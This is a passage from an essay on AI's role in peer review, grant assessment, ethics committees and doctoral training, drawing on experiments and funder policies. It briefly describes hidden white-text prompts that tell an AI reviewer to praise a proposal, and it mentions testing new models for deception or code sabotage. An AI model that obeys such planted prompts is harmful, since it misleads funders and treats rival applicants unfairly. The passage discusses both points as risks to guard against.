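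Human verdicts also vary a great deal. In 2014 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Both committees rejected most papers, so if each accepted about 40, each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. Dougherty and Kiesler report that the organisers concluded the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

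An AI system could apply one standard to every paper. This would improve reviews on questions with a right answer, such as whether a statistical test suits the data, but the benefit is less clear for judging importance. Two botanists may value the tomato paper differently because one cares about farming and the other about how roots recruit bacteria. A single AI score would hide that disagreement without resolving it. Reviewers' inconsistent verdicts are therefore a better reason to have AI look for errors than to let it choose among sound papers.

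### What happened when conferences tried it

The best experiment tested a very modest form of help. For ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues built an AI agent that read each paper and a referee's draft review, then privately suggested improvements to the review. It prompted referees to make vague criticisms specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks, but it wasn't allowed to add criticisms of its own. One referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed to a table in the paper that already gave results for one version, and the referee changed the question to ask about a newer version on a particular dataset.

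The team randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to a control group. Some reviews in the first group got none, mostly because the agent found nothing to improve. Referees updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's effect, because it leaves out the reviews that were already good. If nobody updated the reviews that got no feedback, the rate for all 22,467 would still be 22%.

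Two AI researchers then compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. The team had picked these from reviews whose writers took up most of the suggestions, so the 89% is weak evidence about the typical review. The updated reviews were also longer, by 80 words on average among referees who revised after feedback. This may explain some of the preference, because earlier research that Thakkar and colleagues cite found that people are biased by length when they rate reviews.

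Feedback had no clear effect on acceptance rates. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to receive feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent cost about 50 cents a review, or roughly $11,000 for the whole conference. That is cheap for clearer reviews, but the agent didn't save the referees any work.

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further and had AI write complete reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a leading language model, working in several stages with web search and code execution, produced all of them in less than 24 hours. The team also planted errors in published papers, and the full system caught significantly more of them than a language model without the extra stages. That test compared two ways of using AI, so it doesn't show whether AI catches more errors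 than a human referee.

The conference invited authors, referees and senior committee members to rate both kinds of review, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. The survey was optional, its respondents had chosen to work in AI, and it measured perceived rather than actual accuracy. Still, many of them had just read human and AI reviews of the same papers, so it is hard to argue that AI reviews are useless.

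### Comparing individual criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) covers fields beyond computing and assesses individual criticisms rather than overall impressions. The study split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists in the physical, biological and health sciences judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence from the reviewer. This took them 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism.

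A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human referee had raised, and a second human referee raised 25.8%. By this measure, AI covers a referee's concerns about as well as another referee does, although both miss most of them. Roughly a quarter of the AI's criticisms were not similar to any made by a human referee.

However, AI reviewers repeated each other much more than people did. On a separate measure of overlap between pairs of reviewers, two AIs scored 21.0% and two humans 3.1%. The study concludes that AI should complement human referees, not replace them, and the overlap figures support this. An editor who replaces one of three referees with an AI probably loses little coverage, but an editor who replaces all three gets many of the same criticisms three times. Several models asked to propose research ideas converge in the same way.

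Extra criticisms also make work for authors, who have to answer a point that no human raised whether it identifies a serious error or requests a pointless analysis. *AI-assisted peer review*, a literature review, warns that tools that save referees time may shift the work to authors. Something like this may have happened on a small scale at ICLR, where authors' replies were 6% longer when the referee had been assigned to receive feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of engagement, which is also plausible.

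The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested needed the logs and code to detect hidden faults in automated projects, and human referees probably need them too. A journal worried about flawed AI-generated research may gain more by requiring those files than by adding another reviewer, human or AI.

### The choices open to an editor

Mechanical checks are the easiest part of reviewing to delegate. *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals* proposes that AI check references, trial registration, images and compliance with reporting guidelines before an editor reads the paper, since even well-funded journals can hardly do all this by hand. *Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity* notes that integrity screening typically relies more on fixed rules and statistical cross-checks than on generative AI, which makes it reliable within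 a narrow range. Dougherty and Kiesler cite an analysis that found about 147,000 invented citations in papers from 2025 alone, which shows the need for such checks. The main precaution is to let authors respond before an automated flag counts against them.

For the rest of the review, a journal with enough willing experts can forbid its referees to use AI, as JCI does. A ban suits a small journal in a field where close reading is central, if the editor knows the referees well enough to notice when a report doesn't sound like them. But the journal misses any errors that only AI would have caught. A ban also works badly at the scale of ICLR, where nobody can know thousands of referees and it is hard to prove that one of them used AI.

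Giving referees feedback on their drafts has the strongest experimental support and takes no judgment away from them. An editor whose authors complain about vague or rude reports should probably start there. Feedback won't help an editor who can't find referees.

A journal that wants AI's help checking methods can commission its own AI review, label it and run it on a private system. This answers the confidentiality argument and makes referees less tempted to submit AI text, because the editor already has some. The journal could release the AI review only after collecting the human reports, so that it doesn't anchor the referees. The editor should then tell the authors which of the AI's points they must answer, so that they don't have to act on every criticism in a long list.

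Replacing one human referee with that review would address the shortage more directly. At ICLR 2025, dropping one review in four would have saved about 11,000 reviews. Dougherty and Kiesler ask whether a journal would need more than one human referee if software did the verifying and that person judged significance. The evidence on coverage makes replacing one referee defensible. But relying on a single human would leave the judgment of importance to one person's taste, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that tastes differ considerably.

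Before replacing a human report with an AI review, an editor can test the change. For a few months, the journal collects its usual three human reports plus an AI review. The editor makes a provisional decision using the AI review and two of the human reports, then reads the third and records whether it changes the decision. If it rarely does, the journal can ask for fewer human reports. If it often does, the editor will have learned what kinds of points the AI review misses.

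The case for letting AI accept or reject papers is much weaker. It would be fast and consistent, but the decision takes an editor little time once good reports are in, and authors whose careers depend on it are entitled to reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise. A journal troubled by arbitrary verdicts can instead stop selecting for importance and publish whatever is sound. Referees and AI can then concentrate on whether the work holds up, and readers can decide how important it is to them. The journal eLife has moved partway toward this by publishing first and reviewing afterwards. A funder can't stop selecting in the same way, because it can't afford to support every sound proposal.

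## Deciding what to fund, approve or halt

A funder that turns down a sound proposal may stop the research from ever happening, whereas a journal that turns down a sound paper usually only delays it, because the authors can post it online or send it elsewhere. An ethics committee can forbid a study that already has funding, and a government agency or a company can halt work already under way. These decisions affect what people will find out, so the direction test applies to them more strongly than to journal review. Yet the first funders to restrict AI did so mainly to keep proposals confidential.

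### Why funders kept AI away from reviewers

At a conference in April 2023, the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard another scientist praise ChatGPT as indispensable for reviewing grant proposals. As *Science* reported that year, Siegle and colleagues warned the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, of "a dangerous precedent". In June, NIH banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. NIH explained in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) that nobody can guarantee where AI tools send or store the data. Reviewers who need such technology for accessibility can ask for an exception.

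The Australian Research Council banned generative AI two weeks later, after applicants received reviews that seemed to come from ChatGPT. One still contained the words "regenerate response", which ChatGPT displayed below its answers. In September 2023 the executive committee of the DFG, Germany's main research funder, also ruled out generative AI in reviews to protect confidentiality.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted a more flexible rule. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools that the agency hasn't approved. Taylor (2023) reported in *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* that the agency had approved none at the time.

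Several scientists soon criticized these rules on NIH's blog, pointing out that some AI models run offline, so a reviewer can use one without sending the proposal to anyone. NIH replied that it expected to provide more guidance. Offline models weaken the confidentiality argument for funders, as they do for journals.

The European Research Council (ERC) also objects to reviewers delegating evaluation to AI, even when proposals stay confidential. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) treats confidentiality and "non-delegation of the evaluation task" as separate principles. Reviewers may upload a proposal to a university's internal AI system if contracts keep the data secure, but even then they may not ask it to assess the methods or the novelty. They also may not read an AI summary in place of the proposal or edit a review that AI has drafted. They may use AI to look up the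 topic, polish their wording or translate their report.

| Funder | What reviewers may not do | Would a secure private model meet the stated objection? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2023 | Use generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques | Yes, though the ban would stand until NIH changed it |
| NSF, 2023 | Upload proposals to AI tools that NSF hasn't approved | Yes, once NSF approved the model |
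| ERC, 2026 | Delegate understanding or judging a proposal to AI | No |

The ERC's rule will probably outlast the others, but it goes too far in barring reviewers from asking AI whether their review misses an important point. The rule forbids this because deciding what is important is part of a reviewer's job. Jake Michaelson, a geneticist at the University of Iowa who called the NIH ban a "technophobic retreat", had proposed this use of AI. A reviewer who has read the proposal and written an assessment can reject AI's suggestions. The ICLR experiment, in which AI commented on referees' drafts, also suggests that such help can make reviews clearer.

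European funders can also consult the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The guidelines are not binding, and a funder's own requirements take precedence over them. They state that people who use AI and their institutions remain accountable, and that confidentiality is "non-negotiable". The Commission says it has "clarified and expanded" the guidance on evaluating proposals with AI in its announcement of the October edition, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026).

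Under the third edition, which the European Commission had published five months earlier, funders could use generative AI to improve their internal processes, but the technology "cannot take a role" in evaluating the scientific content of projects. A funder that copied this wording into its own rules should compare it with the October text.

### Too many applications

AI makes proposals quicker to write, but people still have to read them. NIH had seen evidence that AI tools let some investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. In July 2025 it responded with a notice. *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* limits each investigator to six applications a year. It also says NIH won't accept an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it. If NIH discovers this after making an award, it may refer the case for a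 misconduct inquiry or end the grant.

The limit is the better of the two rules because NIH can count applications but will struggle to prove how much of an application AI developed. The limit also protects reviewers from too many proposals, whether people or AI wrote them, though a researcher with seven good ideas will have to hold one back.

Other funders differ in how they treat applicants' use of generative AI. China's science ministry told applicants in its 2023 research conduct guidelines not to use it to produce application materials directly. NSF encourages applicants to state how they used it. The Humboldt Foundation, a German organisation that funds research fellowships, doesn't ask about it, and calls detecting AI text "neither expedient nor feasible" in *The use of generative AI* (2025).

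The foundation can be relaxed because it selects people rather than projects. It considers applicants' careers and publications as well as their proposals, and asks the host researcher how they came into contact with the applicant and the idea. It also reported in December 2025 that AI had failed to write a convincing proposal independently in the foundation's own tests. That may soon change, but the host's account will remain useful even if AI writes excellent proposals.

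UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder in Britain, wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031. In September 2026 it announced eight measures, several of which reduce the reading without using AI. UKRI will limit applications to some popular schemes, make fewer but larger awards for government priorities, and have applicants review one another's proposals more often. It will also interview applicants for riskier awards, which also tests whether they understand what they submitted.

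These measures also have drawbacks. Salmon (2026) explains in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that limiting how many proposals each university may submit moves some of the selection into the university, which may be less experienced at it. A funder's ban on AI for its reviewers might not cover that earlier selection. Salmon also notes that the pressure comes partly from tighter budgets, so keeping AI out of applications wouldn't remove it.

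### How well does AI rank proposals?

Some funders have begun to let AI sort proposals. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain piloted an algorithm that flags immature biomedical proposals for possible removal before peer review, as Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024). UKRI plans to start with a trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made.

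*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) provides some evidence of how such a trial might turn out. Yusuf had six AI models score 2,267 recent British applications in engineering, physical science and social science, then compared the models' rankings with those of the original reviewers and panel members. A rank correlation of 1 means two judges put the proposals in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores when Yusuf averaged ten of its attempts.

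Correlations are hard to picture, so suppose that one judge picks out the best tenth of the proposals and a second judge then rejects the worst half. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, Yusuf's correlations imply roughly these losses:

| First judge | Second judge | Rank correlation | Share of the first judge's best tenth that the second rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Another reviewer | 0.24 | 33% |
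| Reviewer | AI | 0.19 | 36% |
| Panel member | Another panel member | 0.38 | 23% |
| Panel member | AI | 0.14 | 40% |
| Anyone | A coin toss | 0 | 50% |

AI does almost as well as a single reviewer, but mostly because single reviewers agree so little. It does much worse than panel members, although panel members usually read the same reviewers' reports, which probably explains some of their agreement. Yusuf concludes that AI scores are too weak to replace experts on the final panel but might help identify the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer.

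The share of proposals a funder rejects matters as much as whether AI or people reject them. If AI rejected only the tenth of proposals it ranked lowest, instead of the lowest half, the same calculation suggests it would reject about 5% of a reviewer's favourites instead of 36%. Newer and larger models may also rank proposals better than Gemma 3 27B, which is small enough for a funder to run privately.

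Agreement with past decisions doesn't prove good judgment, though. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compared AI scores with those Swedish reviewers gave to applicants for medical fellowships in 1994. The highest correlation was 0.33, about half the correlation between the reviewers themselves, and AI reached it when it read only titles and summaries.

In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), Wennerås and Wold showed that a woman among those applicants had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to receive the same competence score. An AI system that matched the reviewers perfectly would have reproduced their bias. UKRI's retrospective trial has the same limitation, because it will measure how well AI imitates earlier panels. To find out whether AI is better than a panel, UKRI would have to fund some proposals that AI rated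 highly and the panel rejected, then see what became of them.

Applicants will also adapt to an AI judge. The third edition of the European guidelines warns of hidden prompts, which are instructions that people can't see but an AI system may follow, such as white text telling it to praise the proposal. Funders can ban these and scan for them. It is harder to stop applicants from testing hundreds of drafts on a similar model to raise their score, which they couldn't do with a human panel.

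### When AI rejected half the proposals

CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, went further than UKRI's planned trial. It runs on a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI. Its June 2026 call for proposals offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project (CRANE, 2026). One suggested research topic was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control over AI.

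CRANE told applicants that it might use AI "in initial assessment of proposals". It promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would decide the final ranking. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), AI then rejected half the proposals before any person had read them. Academics protested, and within two weeks CRANE agreed to review every application again, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported.

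CRANE could have kept its promise about the final ranking, because people could still rank the remaining proposals. Its promise about accountability meant little for the rejected half, which had no human reviewer to answer for the result. The panel was also meant to balance topics across the awards and favour early-career researchers in a tie, but it couldn't do either with proposals it never saw.

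CRANE had little authority for all this. Its call reserved "discretion over final funding decisions", and it decided to use the tool. UKRI, which provided the money, had announced only two weeks before the first report that it would begin by testing AI on old applications. A national funder that wants to keep AI from rejecting proposals therefore has to make this a condition of its grants to networks like CRANE, as well as including it in its own rules.

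Having people read the proposals would not have taken very long. A full-size proposal to CRANE was limited to 4,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read. One person could read a hundred in about 33 hours, probably far less time than the applicants had spent writing them. If a funder can't spare that time, AI can flag the weakest proposals and a person can read each one before rejecting it. That person should also read some unflagged proposals, without being told which ones were flagged, or the flag will largely determine which proposals are rejected.

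### What an ethics committee decides

An ethics committee decides whether researchers may expose people to the risks of a study. In the United States, its authority comes from the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants. A committee needs at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. Before approving a study, it must find, among other things, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, that participants are selected fairly, and that the researchers will obtain consent or qualify for an exception.

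The committee has clearer authority to refuse a study than most bodies in research. It can demand changes, reject the study, or suspend it later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials can't overturn a rejection, though they may block a study the committee has approved.

Researchers have tried AI on several parts of this work. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) gave four language models seven case studies and asked about eligibility, vulnerable participants, risks and benefits, and the use of placebos. They also had the models write consent documents. With a single prompt, the models sometimes missed risks or misjudged whether a placebo was suitable, but further prompts improved the answers. The consent documents contained all the basic elements but used jargon and left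 out some potential risks.

Seven cases are too few to establish how often AI would miss something serious, and the models are now old. But the results suggest it would be sensible to have AI check an application before the committee meets. In the blood-thinner trial, it could flag that the protocol lists serious bleeds as an expected risk but the consent form mentions only strokes. The researchers could correct this in an afternoon instead of waiting for the next meeting.

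The committee's central judgment, however, should be made by people who can be questioned about it, including the outside member. Suppose the trial would give half the patients a placebo although an older drug already prevents some strokes. AI can estimate how many extra strokes this would cause and find out how other committees have ruled, but the committee members should decide whether it is acceptable to ask patients to take that risk for a clearer answer. Even if an AI system could predict the outside member's vote very accurately, using it in that member's place would deprive participants of the only person on the committee with no stake in the institution.

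Ethics committees are poorly placed to judge research whose results are dangerous. They assess whether a study could hurt its participants, and a study of encryption may have none. Under the Common Rule, they also should not count the possible long-term effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study.

### A request to pause cryptography research

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public.

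The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). This was reportedly a request, so the decision remained with the companies. Their joint statement did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

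The NSA has relied on voluntary cooperation before. In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the agency for review before publishing them. That review took place after the research had produced a result, whereas the request to Anthropic and OpenAI would stop some of the research itself.

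Neither test for reserving tasks for humans fits this case well. A flaw in encryption is just as dangerous if a graduate student finds it by hand, so reserving cryptography for them would not remove the danger. AI makes the problem more urgent because it may find such flaws faster than people can replace the systems that contain them. The useful restrictions are therefore on who learns the method and when.

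In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The announcement supports this, because two companies found weaknesses independently. If both paused, they would learn of further flaws later, and a third group could still find them. Limiting access until the weak algorithms are replaced is easier to defend.

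Secrecy also prevents almost everyone outside the companies and a few governments from examining the findings or disputing how dangerous they are, although everybody who uses a bank or a hospital has a stake in them. There has been at least one outside check. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

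### A 14-day wait before AI improves AI

Anthropic has also restricted its own use of AI. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each of its new frontier models for capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. He described this as an experiment.

The wait keeps the new model from doing capabilities research for two weeks. It doesn't reserve that research for humans, because older models can carry on with it. Its value depends on what people do in that time. They could test whether the new model behaves deceptively or sabotages code before letting it help design its successor, when a fault would be harder to contain. If they do no such tests, the model starts the same work two weeks later and people know no more about these risks than they did before.

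The burden of the wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a new model arrives every six months, 14 days is about 8% of the time between models. If AI shortened the interval to two months, the wait would take up 23% of it, and the company would be under more pressure to drop the rule just as its models were becoming more powerful. The share of research lost would be smaller than these percentages because the older models keep working during the wait.

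A delay at one company may also do little to slow the field. Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that this longer delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic may still catch a fault in one of its own models during the 14-day wait, but it can end the experiment whenever it likes, and the announcement doesn't bind its competitors.

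## Training researchers and keeping their skills

The people who sit on grant panels and ethics committees mostly learned to judge research by doing it, and much of what they did as students was slow work that AI can now finish in minutes. Professors who delegate that work still know how to do it, but first-year students who delegate it may never learn. It can therefore make sense to have students do a task themselves even if AI does it perfectly and experts may delegate it, because students are there to learn the skill as well as to produce the result.

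### Losing a skill, never learning it, and being unable to check

"Deskilling" can refer to two problems. A statistician who has let AI fit every model for ten years may no longer be able to fit one alone, while a student who has always had AI may never have been able to. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" only for the first problem and calls the second "never-skilling". The statistician knows roughly which skills have gone and can practise them again, but the student may not know that anything is missing.

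Being unable to check a machine's work is a separate problem from being unable to do the work, because the two take different skills. Laboratory heads sometimes spot a wrong result in an analysis they couldn't have coded, and people who can do a task by hand may still approve an AI version that contains a mistake. The understanding test depends heavily on checking, since people who can't find fault with a result can't contest it.

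### Experiments on pupils and programmers

In a large classroom experiment published in PNAS in 2025, Bastani and colleagues had about a thousand high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam that everyone took unaided. The hints version raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable harm in the exam, but it didn't clearly improve exam scores either, so most of the practice gain came from the chatbot's help rather than from learning. Fan (2026) summarises this experiment and similar work in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

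In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

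Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the bugs | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
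| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious to begin with. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers one short session with a quiz immediately afterwards.

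More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web calls them mostly junior. At every level of experience, the people without AI scored higher on average. An experienced programmer is still a beginner with an unfamiliar library. A rule for learners should therefore depend on whether someone has the particular skill, regardless of rank, and would cover a professor taking up gene sequencing for the first time.

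### Experienced doctors and lawyers

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

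Such a large drop in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than their rate without it before AI was introduced. AI may have made up for only part of a lost skill, but a change in patients or workload could also explain this.

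Experienced patent lawyers seem to have gained from AI. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) enrolled 133 lawyers at 11 US firms and randomly gave two-thirds of them an AI drafting assistant. After 90 days, access to it had raised draft quality by 0.38 standard deviations. The lawyers then reviewed a patent draft without AI, to test their checking skills. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that lawyers with at least seven years' experience scored 0.45 standard deviations higher if they had used AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them had strong scores and more had weak ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

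Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and seven of them had worked without AI. With groups that small, chance could shift the difference by roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors without the trial detecting it. *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Google ran and funded the study and employed six of its seven authors. The trial gives some reason to treat learners and experts differently, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a rule.

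### What doctoral students are doing

Most evidence on researchers themselves is about how much they use AI. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts of about 226,000 US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to May 2026. It flagged 1.7% of abstracts in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. Mathematics and computer science had the highest share, at 36%. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

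Gross and colleagues then looked up the graduates' jobs on LinkedIn. Among those who had been undergraduates in the United States, graduates with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry. Gross suggested in comments to *Nature* that students who plan to leave academia may use AI more because nobody is likely to judge them on the dissertation, so the finding doesn't show that AI made them worse researchers.

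The detector also measures only writing. It would flag a student who did every experiment without AI but had it write the abstract, and miss one who delegated the whole analysis to AI but wrote the text themselves. I think these figures are good evidence that delegation has become common in doctoral work, but very weak evidence about how it affects skill.

*Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing* (Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 22 early-career social scientists wrote for three days with or without GPT-4. The trial assessed their manuscripts but not what they could do later without AI.

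### How far the findings carry over to scientists

None of these studies measured whether scientists who trained with AI can do science without it. The mathematics pupils solved problems with known answers, whereas doctoral students have to work out what would count as an answer. Doctoral students also chose their subject, so they may care more than the pupils about learning it, but they are under pressure to publish.

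The programming experiment more closely matches research training, because research students constantly have to learn unfamiliar tools. But a doctorate lasts years, and a student who pastes in AI-written code may later have to repair it and learn how it works then, or may paste in a repair and fall further behind. Colonoscopy depends on spotting things by eye many times a day, so it resembles reading microscope slides more than designing an experiment.

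The finding that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them probably applies to researchers too, since it held for both teenagers and professional programmers. The size of the effect doesn't carry over. Both experiments produced a figure of 17%, but the match is a coincidence, and the figure shouldn't be quoted as the loss to science. More capable AI won't remove the problem. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, because people don't even have to think about what to ask.

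### Unaided practice until competent

Heidari and Mohseni propose that early-career researchers not use AI for the parts of a project that build skill until they can do that work and judge its quality on their own. These parts include choosing questions, reading the core literature, choosing and carrying out methods, diagnosing errors, interpreting results and developing an argument. Senior researchers would judge when a student is competent, rather than count repetitions. Until then, a supervisor could allow AI for tasks such as polishing prose.

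Suppose a doctoral student joins the tomato group. In the first year the student reads the main papers on soil bacteria without AI summaries, proposes a question and searches for a method. The student then grows 120 seedlings in 12 trays, treats six of the trays with the bacterium, and compares the 60 treated seedlings with the 60 others. The benefit looks clear, but the supervisor asks how a draught over one tray would have affected the result. Seedlings in the same tray share soil, water and air, so the experiment is closer to six treated cases than 60. When the student reanalyses the data by tray, the benefit is no longer certain.

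AI might well have accounted for the trays correctly right away. The student would then have had the right answer without learning why 60 seedlings counted as six, and might not notice if a later analysis got this wrong.

In the second year the student analyses another experiment correctly, explains the model to the group and finds an error that the supervisor has planted in the code. From then on AI may run such analyses, and the student checks them. But the student is now starting to sequence the bacteria's genes, and again does this unaided. In the third year the student drafts the dissertation's argument alone, then uses AI to improve the English.

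Fourie's *Writing Is Not Thinking* gives a reason for that order. Writing a manuscript also develops the judgment its author will bring to later work, so delegating the first attempt to put a problem into words can improve the text while weakening that judgment. Researchers who write in a second language have the most to gain from help with the prose. They could write the first version in their own language and have AI translate it, so that they still do the thinking without the disadvantage of working in a second language.

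Adding 30 weeks of unaided practice to a four-year doctorate would lengthen it by about 14%. The student would do this practice once for each skill, whereas keeping the same tasks from AI for all researchers would delay every project. Somebody would still have to fund the extra 30 weeks. A supervisor who needs papers has a reason to declare the student competent early, so someone else should share in that judgment.

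Castellacci and colleagues suggest some smaller measures that a department could adopt now. Students could write out a program's logic in plain steps before producing any code, and submit annotated logs of their AI conversations alongside their work. These would help a supervisor see where a student stopped thinking for themselves.

### Calculators did no harm

Castellacci and colleagues doubt that AI is comparable to calculators, spell-checkers and statistical software. They report the argument that people had the same fears about those tools, yet mathematical reasoning, literacy and quantitative judgment survived. But a calculator does a sum that somebody has already decided to do, while AI can also decide which sum to do and what the answer means, and making those decisions is most of a doctoral student's training.

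Schools also commonly teach arithmetic before they let pupils rely on calculators, which is much the same rule that Heidari and Mohseni propose. Statistical software may have done some harm. Many people who can produce a p-value with one click can't say what it means, although some of them would have been confused even without the software.

The comparison is still a good argument against trying to preserve every skill. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. They tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and explain the ideas behind it. A department could make the same distinction and let students delegate syntax to AI from the first day.

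### AI can teach

Several experiments found that people learned more with AI. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to AI raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who asked AI for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, argue that AI can build skill by giving learners good examples tailored to what they are working on.

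These results count against a rule that keeps AI away from students. Heidari and Mohseni don't propose such a rule, because their framework mainly concerns automating research tasks and accepts that people can gain real understanding with AI's help. A clearer rule would let learners ask AI for explanations, hints and criticism, but not have it do the work they are supposed to be learning. The tomato student could ask AI why observations need to be independent, but could not ask it to fit the model.

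This version is fairer to students but harder to enforce, because an ordinary chatbot offers both kinds of help in the same window. A department can provide a tutor that withholds solutions, as Bastani and colleagues did, but students can still open an ordinary chatbot. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the next pilot lowered this only to about 25%.

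### Everyone else is using it

A student who spends six weeks on an analysis competes for jobs with students who used AI to finish theirs in an afternoon. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that, without guidance from institutions, a doctoral student short of time and money does best by copying AI's output. They also cite a simulation in which early adopters of AI gain at first, but acceptance rates fall for everyone as submissions rise. Students could all end up with less skill and no better chance of publication.

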